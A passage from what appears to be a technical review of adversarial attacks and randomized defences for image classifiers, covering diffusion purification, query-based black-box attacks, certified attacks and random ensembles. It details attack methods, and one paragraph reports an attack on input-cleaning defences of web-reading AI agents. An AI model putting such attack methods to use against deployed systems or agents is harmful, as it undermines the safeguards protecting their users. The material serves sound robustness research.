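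Liu's figure is anomalous, since it also came from recomputed gradients. Kassis and colleagues attribute the gap to faults in the code. They also repeated Liu's stricter test, which cleans the final picture 20 times and counts the attack as successful if any of the 20 classifications is wrong. With ten draws per step, they measured 30.86% accuracy, compared with Liu's 56.25%.

### One cleaning or a vote

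DiffPure is designed to clean each picture once. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue in *DiffHammer* that testing only one cleaning per picture hides the risk that an attacker could succeed by resubmitting it. They also argue that gradients from different random cleanings can conflict, so their attack concentrates on the vulnerable cleanings.

Kassis and colleagues reran several attacks with corrected gradients, using ten draws per step and up to 100 steps. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, first requiring the classifier to be right after all ten cleanings, then taking a majority vote over the ten. The classifier is larger than the one they used for the single-cleaning test.

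| Attack | DiffPure, all ten right | DiffPure, vote | GDMP, all ten right | GDMP, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPDA | 32.81% | 72.27% | 27.73% | 53.52% |
| AutoAttack, exact gradient | 17.19% | 39.45% | 7.03% | 16.80% |
| DiffAttack, exact gradient | 15.63% | 39.45% | 3.91% | 14.45% |
| DiffHammer, exact gradient | 10.16% | 38.28% | 7.81% | 25.39% |

The figures for all ten make the attacks look stronger than ten submissions of one altered picture would. The test cleans the picture ten times at every attack step and stops at the first wrong answer, so an attack can get up to 1,000 chances. If the classifier had a 0.5% chance of getting a picture wrong after each cleaning, and the attack did not raise that chance, the test would still count the attack as successful 99.3% of the time. Running the same test on unattacked pictures would show how much of the effect is luck.

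An attack is less likely to succeed by luck when the defence takes a vote over several cleanings, especially if there are many. With 128 cleanings, accuracy under AutoAttack rose to 47.72% for DiffPure and 32.81% for GDMP, although the attacker also averaged over 128 draws. On ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 4/255, DiffPure's accuracy with a vote over eight cleanings was 29.69% or 32.81%, depending on the classifier.

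Kassis and colleagues then replaced the norm budget ε with a limit on LPIPS, a learned measure of visual similarity. Their low-frequency attack changes neighbouring pixels together, using filters optimised separately for each point in the picture. Such smooth changes are harder for noise to drown out. With 128 votes on CIFAR-10, DiffPure kept at most 3.13% accuracy, and with eight votes on ImageNet it kept none. These results show that the vote fails against such changes, but they are not comparable with the figures at 8/255, because the attacker may change individual pixels by more.

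### Whether the protection comes from the randomness

Nie and colleagues had already found that replacing the random denoising steps with deterministic ones, while keeping the initial noise, lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 70.64% to 39.86% and raised clean accuracy slightly.

Liu and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024), studied an attacker who also knows the random choices. They conclude that diffusion defences mainly use randomness to hide effective attack directions and can do little to remove a perturbation. *Shared Vulnerabilities* gives some support for this by mapping how cleaned pictures respond to perturbations. Its maps show that cleaning often weakens or redirects perturbations but seldom restores the original response.

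An attacker who knows the random draws is stronger than the usual white-box attacker, so the finding does not show that secret noise is useless. But it means that the name "purification" is misleading, and that a result against an attacker who uses few draws may mostly measure the noise in that attacker's gradient. On one CIFAR-10 image, Kassis and colleagues found that the gradient kept getting less noisy up to about 64 draws, whereas earlier attacks typically used 10 to 20.

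### What an exact gradient guarantees

None of these attacks is guaranteed to find the worst perturbation. BPDA is not even guaranteed to move in the right direction. The adjoint method's gradient approaches the correct one only as the solver's error goes to zero, and the surrogate process gives the correct gradient for a different defence. Recomputation, when done correctly, gives the exact gradient for each random draw, and anyone can check the recomputation by comparing the recomputed images with the stored ones.

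*DiffBreak* makes a stronger claim in one theorem, that the attack adversarially optimises the diffusion model's own weights. In fact, the attack changes only the model's input. For smooth networks, the proof shows only that the averaged gradient is unbiased, which is true of any correct use of EOT and doesn't guarantee that the attack will find the worst perturbation.

A cleaner's exact gradient can be of little use to an attacker. For example, suppose a picture is a single number, clean pictures are always +1 or −1 with equal frequency, and the defender adds noise with variance 0.1. The best estimate of the clean picture from the noisy value z is tanh(10z). When the clean picture is +1, z is typically near 1, where the gradient is about 0.00000008. The average gradient is 0.024, but about 97% of it comes from the 1.3% of draws in which z falls below 0.3. An attacker with 20 draws gets none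 of these about three times in four, and one with 128 draws gets none 18% of the time. The tiny gradient has the right sign in this one-number example, but in a real picture the signs of thousands of tiny gradients may reflect something else.

The rerun attacks also show that a correct gradient does not guarantee finding the worst-case perturbation. With the same exact gradients, DiffHammer brought DiffPure's robust accuracy seven points lower than plain AutoAttack did when all ten cleanings had to be right. Kassis and colleagues attribute such differences to chance, but this one amounts to 18 pictures out of 256, which is more than two standard errors if the runs are treated as independent. Against GDMP under a vote, DiffHammer was the weaker attack, leaving robust accuracy almost nine points higher. Each attack missed some perturbations that the other found, so the lowest figure in the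 table is only an upper limit on the defence's true robust accuracy.

### Evaluations in 2026

Exact gradients are now available, but researchers do not always use them. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) uses BPDA, averaged over random draws, because differentiating through the denoising is too demanding. BPDA performed poorly against image purifiers, so the paper's results are weak evidence of robustness. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) presents another exact-gradient method for diffusion-based and energy-based purifiers, but still lists memory use and unstable results from randomness as obstacles.

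Researchers also have not settled on which attack to use when testing these defences. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) cites several findings that AutoAttack overestimates the robustness of diffusion defences, but still uses AutoAttack with full gradients so that its results can be compared with those of adversarial training.

*TARO* (2026) tested its own defence with the low-frequency attack and 20 draws. Two standard diffusion defences fell to 0.0% on CIFAR-10, while the new one held up much better. It also held up much better against images made to fool a version of DiffPure, but that test is mild because the attacker did not optimise against the new defence.

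*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) attacked cleaning methods for AI agents that read web pages, using 60 online-shop pages. For the randomised methods, it used two random draws per attack step and scored the results on fresh draws. An attacker who knew the defence lowered accuracy from 40.0% to 8.3% when the defence was JPEG compression, and from 39.6% to 12.1% when it was added Gaussian noise.

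## Attacks that see only the answers

A black-box attacker sees only the classifier's answers, so it has no gradients to average. A score-based attack uses the label and its confidence scores, while a decision-based attack uses only the label. Both compare the answers for slightly different images to work out how to change the image, so a defender can disrupt them by making the answers noisy.

### Finding a direction from scores

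Let f(x) be the lead of the true label's score over the best wrong label's score. The attacker wants to make it negative. A finite-difference attack picks a random direction u, moves the picture by a small probe μ along it, and computes

( f(x + μu) − f(x) ) / μ · u

Averaging this over many directions approximates the gradient of f. NES, one of the first attacks of this type, uses this estimate. The Square attack needs only the sign of the difference. It recolours a random square in the picture and keeps the change if f falls.

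Suppose the lead changes by 0.5 per unit of distance along u. A probe of 0.01 then changes it by 0.005. If the defender adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each answer, the noise in the difference between two answers has a standard deviation of 0.14, 28 times the change the attacker is trying to measure. The sign of the difference is then right 51.4% of the time, compared with 50% for a random guess.

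The attacker can submit each picture M times and average the answers, which divides the noise by √M. If the noise in each answer has standard deviation σ and the true change between the two pictures' answers is Δ, then with M = 8σ²/Δ² the change is twice the noise left in the difference between the averages. The attacker then gets the sign of the change right about 98% of the time.

| Noise in each answer | Probe | True change | Queries for one direction |
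|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 1,600 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 6,400 |
| 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 25,600 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 64 |

The number of queries needed grows with the variance of the noise, so doubling σ quadruples it. A probe ten times as large cuts it a hundredfold, but the score curves over longer distances, so the difference estimates the gradient less accurately. The attacker doesn't have to measure every direction this precisely, because errors partly cancel over many directions, as they do in PGD with one noise draw per step.

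### Noise added to the input

Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, reported that adding a little noise to each submitted image stops most query attacks while hardly affecting accuracy. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, concluded that earlier work had overestimated how well small noise works, because an attacker can respond by using larger probes.

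A linear score shows why the probe size matters. Let ν be the standard deviation of the defender's noise in each pixel value, and let the attacker draw u from a standard Gaussian. A steeper score amplifies the noise and the probe equally, so the slope cancels, and the attacker misjudges whether a step helps with probability

arctan( √2 · ν/μ ) / π

This is 4% when the noise is a tenth of the probe, 30% when they are equal, and 49% when the noise is 20 times the probe.

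Qin and colleagues also found that the ratio ν/μ controls the defence, but their theorems do not prove that the defence works. The first gives an upper bound on the number of queries a finite-difference attack needs to approach a stationary point. The bound grows as (ν/μ + 0.71)², so at a ratio of 20 it is about 860 times its noise-free value. A larger upper bound means a weaker guarantee for the attacker, who may still succeed quickly. Their theorem on random search gives an upper bound on the probability of misjudging a step. With Gaussian directions, this bound is at least about 2ν/μ, so it exceeds 1 and is uninformative once the noise is more than half the probe.

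When an attacker averages M answers at x, the result approaches a fixed number as M grows, the mean of f over the noise. This mean varies no faster than f does, and an attacker who knew it exactly would face no noise. Qin and colleagues infer that averaging has a limited effect from a further theorem, whose bound contains a term that remains however large M gets. That term therefore comes from a loose proof, and the practical limit on averaging is the query budget.

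The experiments allowed 10,000 queries per image and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The table shows how often attacks failed on a CIFAR-10 network with ν = 0.02.

| Attack and total queries | No averaging | 5 answers averaged | 10 answers averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES, 10,000 | 48.4% | 45.2% | 44.3% |
| NES, 10,000 × answers averaged | 48.4% | 36.1% | 34.2% |
| Square, 10,000 | 30.1% | 16.2% | 12.1% |
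| ECO (another search attack), 10,000 | 72.0% | 76.1% | 79.3% |

With a fixed query budget, averaging ten answers per step leaves an attack a tenth as many steps. Averaging was still worthwhile for Square, but not for ECO. NES gained little, but its probe in this test was only 0.001, a twentieth of the noise. In another test, with noise and probe both at 0.01, NES almost never failed.

Qin and colleagues then tuned the probe and the averaging for each attack, on a larger CIFAR-10 network. Noise of 0.02 lowered clean accuracy from 96.6% to 93.6%, and NES failed on only 5% of pictures and Square on 11.6%. After the network was fine-tuned on noisy pictures, it had 92.4% clean accuracy with noise of 0.05, and the failure rates rose to 51.6% for NES and 37.8% for Square. Adding the same noise to an adversarially trained network raised Square's failure rate from 49.9% to 73.0% and lowered the network's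 clean accuracy by about two points.

### Noise added inside the network

Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, add the noise to hidden layers instead. They count an attack as successful if the true label no longer has the highest average score, and they assume that the noise leaves every average score unchanged. Under that assumption, the defence makes adversarial examples harder to find but does not remove any.

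Their main theorem relates the attacker's chance of misjudging a step to an arctangent. For a linear score, the exact probability is the formula above, with ν/μ multiplied by the ratio of the gradient's length with respect to the noisy layer to its length with respect to the picture. A defender therefore does best to add noise where the score is most sensitive to it, as far as clean accuracy allows. The probability cannot exceed one half, so beyond some point more noise barely raises it.

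The measurements only partly support this. When Nguyen and colleagues added the same noise to one layer at a time, accuracy under the Square attack followed the gradient length in a vision transformer. In the convolutional network VGG19, however, the layer with the second-longest gradient gave the lowest accuracy of the four tested.

At equal clean accuracy, hidden noise usually protected better than input noise. After 10,000 Square queries on CIFAR-10, VGG19 kept 58.4% accuracy with hidden noise and 27.1% with input noise, both at a clean accuracy of about 94.9%. On ImageNet the advantage was often small. The transformer DeiT kept 69.1% with hidden noise and 67.2% with input noise, compared with 0% without a defence.

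Averaging removed much of this protection. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, accuracy under the Square attack was:

| Answers averaged | Total queries | Input noise | Hidden noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 52.9% | 54.5% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 42.0% | 45.1% |
| 5 | 5,000 | 34.8% | 40.4% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 35.0% | 37.3% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 13.3% | 21.1% |

Averaging ten answers made the attack stronger even without extra queries. At a slightly lower noise level, accuracy with hidden noise was still 52.8% against an attacker who used 10,000 queries without averaging. The first accuracy figures in such evaluations therefore mostly reflect an attacker who did not adapt.

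### Biased scores instead of noisy ones

Averaging cancels random noise but not a consistent error. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) describes a deterministic defence that relies on this. The defence alters the confidence scores it returns so that the gradient an attacker would estimate from them points away from the true one. The top label stays the same, and the absolute changes to the scores can total at most 0.5.

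A random-search attacker with a very small probe misjudges a fraction θ/π of its steps, where θ is the angle between the altered gradient and the true one. Javeri and colleagues prove that the fraction is at least θ/π minus a correction for curvature. This lower bound guarantees the defender a minimum rate of attacker error, which an upper bound would not, but the correction grows with the number of pixel values. For a CIFAR-10 picture and a probe of 0.01, the correction is about 12 times the sum of two ratios of curvature to gradient length. At an angle of 50 degrees, the bound is positive only if that sum is below 0.023.

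Their theorem on finite-difference attacks has the same weakness as the one by Qin and colleagues. It gives only an upper bound on the attacker's error, but they treat the growth of that bound as proof that the attacker fails.

The average angle measured on ten CIFAR-10 pictures stayed around 25 to 28 degrees throughout a Square attack. At 28 degrees, an attacker misjudges about 16% of very small steps. Any direction less than 90 degrees off still lowers the true lead, so the defence slows the attack but doesn't block it.

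With 1,000 queries and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, the Square attack succeeded on 30.7% of CIFAR-10 pictures against this defence, compared with 80.5% under input noise, 64.1% under noise on the scores and 99.4% without a defence. The extra computation made each prediction take about 15% longer. On an ImageNet transformer, the attack succeeded on 33.8% of pictures, while an older defence that also distorts the scores reduced this to 26.7%.

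Javeri and colleagues also tested two adaptive versions of Square on that transformer. One averages ten answers and succeeded on 24.0% of pictures. The other reverses direction when progress stalls and succeeded on 30.1%, which they treat as the worst case. If these tests used the same ℓ∞ budget, the ordinary attack was stronger than both. This is unsurprising for averaging, because repeating a query to a deterministic defence gives no new information. An attack designed to estimate and undo the bias would be a harder test.

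Because the top label never changes, the defence has no effect on an attacker who ignores the scores. Nguyen and colleagues had tested the older score-distorting defence against SignFlip, a label-only attack. A ResNet-50 kept 20.4% accuracy with that defence and 20.5% without it, whereas input noise raised accuracy to 85.5%.

### Following the boundary with noisy labels

A label-only attacker can still locate the decision boundary, where the answer changes. HopSkipJump, a 2019 attack by Jianbo Chen, Michael Jordan and Martin Wainwright, starts from any misclassified picture and repeats three steps:

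1. Run a binary search along the line to the original picture, to find a point on the boundary.
2. Submit many pictures scattered around that point. Add up the displacements that gave a wrong label and subtract those that gave the true one. The result points roughly straight across the boundary, into the region of wrong labels.
3. Take a step in that direction, so that the next binary search ends closer to the original.

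On an image with 784 pixels, the binary search takes about 15 queries. If one answer in twenty is wrong, all 15 are right only 46% of the time, and an early mistake sends the search to the wrong half of the line. *PopSkipJump* (Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause, 2021) redesigned the attack for stochastic classifiers.

PopSkipJump assumes that the probability of the true label rises along the line in an S-shaped curve. At position t it is

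τ + (1 − 2τ) / ( 1 + e^(−4s(t − z)) )

Here z is the position of the boundary, s the steepness of the curve and τ the chance of a wrong answer far from the boundary. The attack starts by treating every combination of these three values on a grid as equally likely. It queries the position whose answer should give the most information about them, updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule and repeats. After every ten queries, it estimates how many pictures step 2 will need, and it stops searching when this estimate differs from the previous one by ten pictures or fewer.

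For step 2, the attack chooses the number of pictures n so that its direction is as accurate, on average, as HopSkipJump's would be without noise. If C is the noise-free cosine with the true direction and d the number of pixel values, then

n ≈ (d − 1) · C² / ( (1 − C²) · α² )

The quantity α measures how strongly the answers depend on the displacement. At a sharp boundary without noise, it is √(2/π), or about 0.80. Random wrong answers at a rate τ multiply α by 1 − 2τ, so an error rate of 5% requires 1.23 times as many queries, 25% requires four times as many and 45% requires a hundred times as many. A gradual boundary, where the probability of the true label rises steadily from 0 to 1 over some width, can require more queries. If the scatter of the pictures is a tenth of that width, α falls to 0.2 and the attack needs 16 times as many queries as at a sharp boundary. If the scatter is a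 hundredth of the width, the attack needs about 1,600 times as many.

For this reason, PopSkipJump scatters its pictures more widely than HopSkipJump, by a factor of about 220 on MNIST. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues first checked that the wider scatter did not harm HopSkipJump on noise-free networks.

They derive the formula for n from two assumptions, the S-shaped curve and a flat boundary, and prove it in the limit where n and d are both large. The S shape is an empirical observation that held for almost all the pictures they inspected. No theorem guarantees that the whole attack finds the nearest adversarial example on a deep network. When they multiplied HopSkipJump's number of pictures in step 2 by up to five, its results for a given total number of queries hardly changed, so they concluded that the formula is not essential to the attack's success.

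The table shows results on 500 MNIST pictures when a random wrong label replaces some of the answers. Each cell gives the median distance from the original picture to the boundary point found (smaller is better for the attacker) and the median number of queries.

| Wrong labels | HopSkipJump | HopSkipJump, vote over three answers | PopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 (12,844) | 0.59 (38,532) | 0.60 (14,270) |
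| 5% | 2.16 (13,333) | 0.75 (42,009) | 0.63 (17,856) |
| 10% | 3.67 (13,108) | 1.32 (40,813) | 0.65 (17,931) |

With 10% wrong labels, PopSkipJump nearly matched the noise-free HopSkipJump using 40% more queries. The query count barely rises between 5% and 10% wrong labels, perhaps because the search allowed only two values of τ.

The attack also reached about the same distances as HopSkipJump did on the underlying networks when it was used against dropout, Gaussian input noise and random cropping. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues conclude that these defences offer almost no extra robustness to decision-based attacks. This holds for distance, but at high noise levels an attack could need a million queries, which a service could notice or block.

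The distance also overstates the attacker's success, because the evaluators used the network's true probabilities to move each result exactly onto the boundary, where the true label and a wrong one are equally likely. A short distance shows that the attacker found a good direction, but it must go further in that direction to fool most draws.

### An attack with a proved success rate

None of these attacks guarantees that the picture it returns will work. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Certifiable Black-Box Attacks with Randomized Adversarial Examples*, give a guarantee of a different kind, for a whole distribution of pictures. The attacker chooses a centre x′ and a type of noise, such as Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and looks for a centre where

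P( f(x′ + noise) ≠ y ) ≥ p

Here f(x) is the label the classifier returns, and p is a target such as 0.9. The attacker submits N noisy copies of x′, counts the wrong labels and computes a Clopper–Pearson bound, the standard exact lower limit for a proportion. If 95 of 100 copies get wrong labels, the true probability of a wrong label is at least 0.898 with 95% confidence. If all 100 do, it is at least 0.970.

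Starting from a centre that meets the target, the attacker moves it towards the original picture. By the main theorem, a shift δ keeps the success probability at or above p without any new queries if, for Gaussian noise,

‖δ‖ ≤ σ · ( Φ⁻¹(q) − Φ⁻¹(p) )

where q is the lower bound at the old centre, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function and ‖δ‖ is the ℓ2 length. With σ = 0.25, q = 0.97 and p = 0.9, the attacker can move the centre by 0.15. This is the argument of randomised smoothing in reverse, since it keeps a wrong label in place instead of the right one. After each shift, the attacker can submit a new batch, compute a new bound and move again.

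The confidence level is 1 − α, the same as for the Clopper–Pearson bound, where α is now the accepted chance of error. For noise without a simple formula, the attacker must also estimate two distribution functions by simulation. A second theorem gives a confidence of (1 − α)(1 − 2e^(−2NΔ²))² in this case, where N is the number of simulated samples and Δ is the tolerated error in each estimate. With α = 0.05 and N = 1,000, the confidence is 92% for Δ = 0.05 but 1% for Δ = 0.02. The simulations need no queries, so the attacker can easily increase N.

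Either figure applies to one batch. An attacker who tests 20 centres and keeps one that passes has given chance 20 opportunities to produce a false pass. The attacker should use a smaller α or test the final centre on fresh samples.

The target probability and confidence level set a minimum number of queries. Even if every copy gets a wrong label, certifying p = 0.9 with 95% confidence takes 29 queries, and certifying p = 0.99 with 99.9% confidence takes 688. Searching for a centre multiplies this number. Hong and colleagues allowed up to 10,000 queries per picture on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on ImageNet. They report certified attacks on 92.54% of pictures for a CIFAR-10 ResNet.

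The attack minimises the perturbation but does not keep it within a fixed budget, and the noise adds considerably to its size. Gaussian noise alone has an ℓ2 length of about σ√d before pixel values are clipped to the valid range. On CIFAR-10, when σ is above 0.09, this length exceeds 5, the limit that Hong and colleagues set for the rival ℓ2 attacks. They acknowledge that large noise may be visible and suggest removing it with a diffusion model. The guarantee then applies only if the attacker also denoised the images used to compute the bound.

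The bound applies to the distribution as a whole, not to each picture. Against a fixed classifier, a sampled picture either always works or never does, so p = 0.9 means that at least 90% of them always work. The attacker can send a new sample without testing it first, which helps against defences that detect long runs of similar queries. Failure to find a certified centre proves nothing about the classifier's robustness.

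When the target is a stochastic classifier, each answer depends on both the attacker's noise and the defender's random draw. The Clopper–Pearson bound still holds if the draws are independent and their distribution does not change between queries. The shift theorem also still holds for Gaussian noise, because its proof works for an error probability as well as for a yes-or-no error. The guarantee covers the average over both sources of randomness, so a sampled image that fools the classifier once may fail the next time.

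If the defender answers by a vote, the attacker should compute the bound from the votes themselves. For a vote between two labels, a lower bound of 0.9 on the average error of single draws still implies that at least 80% of the sampled pictures would defeat a vote over enough draws. If more than a fifth of them had an error probability of one half or less, the average error would be below 0.9. Hong and colleagues compared their method with HopSkipJump and 15 other attacks on randomised defences, but not with PopSkipJump, the earlier attack designed for noisy labels.

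## Limits that no attack can exceed

An attack that reaches an error probability of 0.25 shows that e*, the highest error probability within the budget, is at least 0.25. A certificate limits e* from the other side, so

error found by an attack ≤ e* ≤ certified limit

The attack reaches 0.25 and the certified limit is 0.39, so e* lies between these values. Only a stronger attack or a tighter proof can narrow the range. For robust accuracy, an attack gives the upper limit instead, and a certificate gives the lower one.

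### How much a random choice can gain

The matching penny gap of Gnecco Heredia and colleagues, the attacker's loss from having to choose before the draw, has a simple formula. For one labelled picture, let V be the set of members that the attacker could fool separately and S any set that a single perturbation fools together. The gap is

π = P(V) − max P(S)

Two equally likely members that the attacker can fool separately but not together give a gap of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

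The gap also gives an exact formula for a whole set of pictures. A classifier's adversarial risk is its highest error probability within the budget, averaged over the pictures. For a single member, this is the share of pictures on which the attacker can fool it, so the members' average risk equals the average of P(V). The ensemble's own risk is the average of max P(S). Subtracting one from the other gives

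risk of the ensemble = average risk of its members − average gap

A random ensemble is therefore never worse than its members are on average. It beats its best member only if the average gap exceeds the difference between the members' average risk and the best member's risk. With two equally likely members whose risks are 0.4 and 0.6, the average gap must exceed 0.1.

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues give examples of both extremes. The gap is zero when the decision boundaries are parallel, like concentric circles. A perturbation that moves a picture into the smallest circle within reach also moves it into all the larger ones, so the attacker can fool every vulnerable member at once. The same argument applies whenever each region lies inside the next.

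At the other extreme, the ensemble contains infinitely many linear classifiers, each with its boundary at a distance of exactly ε from the only picture, in a direction drawn uniformly at random. The attacker can fool any one of them, but each perturbation fools only the classifier whose boundary lies in that direction, and the probability of drawing that classifier is zero. The ensemble therefore has a risk of 0, although every member has a risk of 1. This result depends on the distance to each boundary being exactly equal to the attacker's budget. In two dimensions, a budget 10% larger would let one perturbation fool 14% of the members. The example also has only one picture, so a classifier that always gives that picture's label would also have a risk of 0.

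### Bounds from the members' own risks

Suppose the defender picks one of two members with probabilities q and 1 − q, and their risks are r₁ and r₂. Let c be the share of pictures on which the attacker can fool either member but not both together. On those pictures the gap is the smaller of q and 1 − q, and elsewhere it is zero, so

risk = q·r₁ + (1 − q)·r₂ − c · min(q, 1 − q)

As q varies, the risk follows two straight lines that meet at q = ½, so it is always lowest at q = 0, ½ or 1. Dbouk and Shanbhag proved this in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*. Mixing helps only if c is larger than the difference between r₁ and r₂, and the lowest risk is then (r₁ + r₂ − c)/2. For example, if r₁ = 0.50, r₂ = 0.56 and c = 0.2, the lowest risk is 0.43. A search that finds a unique optimum at q = 0.9, as happened with boosted adversarial training, must have used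 an attack that missed some perturbations.

A similar calculation exposes the 55% accuracy on CIFAR-10 that Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters*, reported for that defence. The attacker can fool its second network, which answers 20% of the time, on every picture. If its first network is as vulnerable as a single adversarially trained one, the attacker can fool it on 58% of pictures. Aiming at the first network where it is vulnerable and at the second elsewhere causes an error of at least

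0.58 × 0.8 + 0.42 × 0.2 = 0.548

The mixture's accuracy therefore cannot exceed about 45%.

For M members with risks sorted from lowest to highest, Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that every choice of probabilities gives

min over k of (rₖ / k) ≤ risk ≤ r_M

When all the risks equal r, the lower bound is r/M, because the most probable member has a probability of at least 1/M and an attacker who always aims at it fools it on a share r of the pictures. With risks of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, the ratios are 0.5/1 = 0.5, 0.6/2 = 0.3 and 0.9/3 = 0.3, so no mixture can have a risk below 0.3. Adding a second member with more than twice the first one's risk can never improve on the first alone.

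The upper bound means that a random ensemble is never worse than its worst member, whereas an ensemble that averages its members' scores can be. Suppose two members are each vulnerable on a different one of two pictures. If each member's mistake is confident enough to outweigh the other's correct score, the averaged ensemble fails on both pictures, although each member fails on only one. An ensemble that picks one of the two members at random fails on each picture half the time.

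### BARRE

Dbouk and Shanbhag used these results to design a training method called BARRE. It first trains one network with ordinary adversarial training. Each additional network starts as a copy of the previous one and trains on adversarial examples made against the whole current ensemble, including itself. This keeps the new network from becoming easy to attack, which is the flaw that made boosted adversarial training fail.

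BARRE also adjusts the probabilities periodically. It attacks the training pictures, counts how often each member is fooled, lowers the probabilities of the members fooled most often and rescales. This converges to the best probabilities if the attack is always optimal, though the proof guarantees only slow convergence. This search is unnecessary for two or three members. With three, the best probabilities are always among ten fixed candidates, one of which is (½, ¼, ¼).

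The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under ARC, at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The middle column is for a random ensemble whose members were adversarially trained separately.

| Network and number of members | Single network | Separately trained members | BARRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, 5 | 41.99% | 45.77% | 47.35% |
| MobileNetV1, 5 | 46.22% | 49.57% | 49.91% |
| ResNet-18, 4 | 48.72% | 51.43% | 52.13% |

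Most of the improvement over a single network comes simply from having several members. The lower bound would allow a much larger improvement, since five ResNet-20 networks that each have the single network's risk of 58% could in principle have a joint risk as low as 11.6%. The actual joint risk is 52.7%, because perturbations that fool one member tend to fool the others too.

The clearer advantage is in computation. Four ResNet-20 networks trained with BARRE kept 46.44% accuracy while running one network per prediction. Four trained with MRBoost kept 46.34%, but MRBoost averages all its members, so each prediction needed four times the computation. None of these accuracies is certified, and the lattice climber attack has since found perturbations on BARRE ensembles that the ARC attack missed.

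### Whether randomness helps at all

Theorems about the value of randomness reach seemingly contradictory conclusions because they make different assumptions about which classifiers the defender may use and what penalty the attacker incurs.

*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* gives an example in which each picture is a single number. Half the pictures are at 0 with label −1, and a quarter each are at −1 and 1 with label +1. The attacker may move a picture by up to 1. Classifier f₁ answers +1 only below −0.5, and f₂ answers +1 only above 0.5. The attacker can make either classifier wrong on every picture, so each has a risk of 1 when used alone. If the defender tosses a coin to choose between them, the attacker can still fool both on every picture with label +1 by moving it to 0, where both answer −1. But moving a picture from 0 to the left or right can fool only one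 of them, so the attack on these pictures succeeds half the time. The coin toss therefore has a risk of ¾.

No other mixture of f₁ and f₂ does better. An attacker who moves the outer pictures to 0 and sends those at 0 left or right with equal probability causes an error of ¾ against each classifier, and so against every mixture of them. The paper proves that, for any set of classifiers and any number of labels, the lowest risk a mixture can approach equals the highest risk an attacker can force, exactly or as a limit, without seeing the mixture. The attacker may need to randomise to do this.

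A classifier that always answers −1 has a risk of ½ in this example. It beats the coin toss without randomness, but it is not one of the two classifiers the defender was allowed to use.

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that when there are two labels, every stochastic classifier has a deterministic counterpart at least as robust. The gap formula gives a short derivation. Let p(x) be the probability that the stochastic classifier answers +1 on picture x. The defender could give each answer with the same probability by drawing a threshold t uniformly between 0 and 1 and answering +1 if p(x) > t. Each threshold defines a deterministic classifier. The region where it answers +1 shrinks as t rises, so these regions are nested and the matching penny gap is zero. The stochastic classifier's risk is therefore the average of the thresholds' risks, and at least one threshold does no worse than the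 average. In the example, thresholds below ½ have a risk of 1 and the others have a risk of ½, which average to ¾.

The deterministic counterpart usually takes more computation than the random classifier. The counterpart of a random ensemble is a weighted vote, which requires running every member. The counterpart of a classifier that adds noise to its input is a vote over all possible noise, with a cut-off that may differ from one half.

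The same argument shows when mixing is useless. The region where a weighted vote outputs +1 is a union of intersections of the regions where its members output +1. If a family of two-label classifiers already contains a classifier for every region that can be built this way, no random ensemble drawn from it has a risk below the infimum of its deterministic members' risks. The family of all possible classifiers has this property. Linear classifiers do not, because the intersection of two half-planes can be a wedge. *Mixed Nash Equilibria* reports a test in which one class formed a cluster between two clusters of the other, and the defender had ten random linear classifiers. The best mixture beat the best single classifier once the attack budget exceeded 2.

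With three labels, the deterministic counterpart may not exist. Suppose three pictures, one with each label, are at the corners of a triangle with sides of 1.9, and the budget is 1. The attacker can move any two pictures to the same point, but not all three. A deterministic classifier protects a picture only if it gives that picture's label to every point the attacker can move the picture to. Some of those points can also be reached from each of the other pictures, so the classifier can protect only one of the three, and its risk is at least ⅔. A stochastic classifier can choose between two pictures' labels with equal probability wherever those pictures could meet, which gives a risk of ½. Image classifiers usually have many labels, so the two-label theorem does not rule out a benefit from randomising them.

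Pinot and colleagues proved in 2020 that, for two labels and any deterministic classifier with a continuous score, some mixture does better. Their model subtracts a penalty from the attacker's gain for each altered picture, either a fixed λ or an amount that grows with the distance moved. With the fixed penalty, a deterministic classifier that the attacker can fool has a loss of 1 − λ on a picture. A mixture that chooses with equal probability between this classifier and one that the attacker cannot fool has a loss of 0.5 − λ, because the attack succeeds half the time but incurs the full penalty. With λ = 0.2, the mixture's loss is 0.3, while the average loss of the two separate classifiers is 0.4. Mixing helps here even though the matching penny gap is zero.

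This benefit disappears as the penalty λ shrinks to zero. The mixtures in the theorem use the original classifier with probability above 1 − λ, so at λ = 0.01 they use it for more than 99% of predictions. Standard evaluations do not penalise the attacker for altering an image, which corresponds to λ = 0.

| Result | Classifiers allowed | Attacker | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinot and colleagues | Continuous scores, two labels | Pays for changes | Some mixture beats any given deterministic classifier |
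| *Mixed Nash Equilibria* | Any chosen set | Free, may randomise | The best mixture's risk equals what an attacker can force without seeing the mixture |
| Gnecco Heredia and colleagues, gap formula | Any chosen set | Free | A mixture beats its best member only if the gap is large enough |
| Gnecco Heredia and colleagues, thresholds | Two labels, including votes over all draws | Free | Some deterministic classifier does at least as well |

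### A certificate for Gaussian noise

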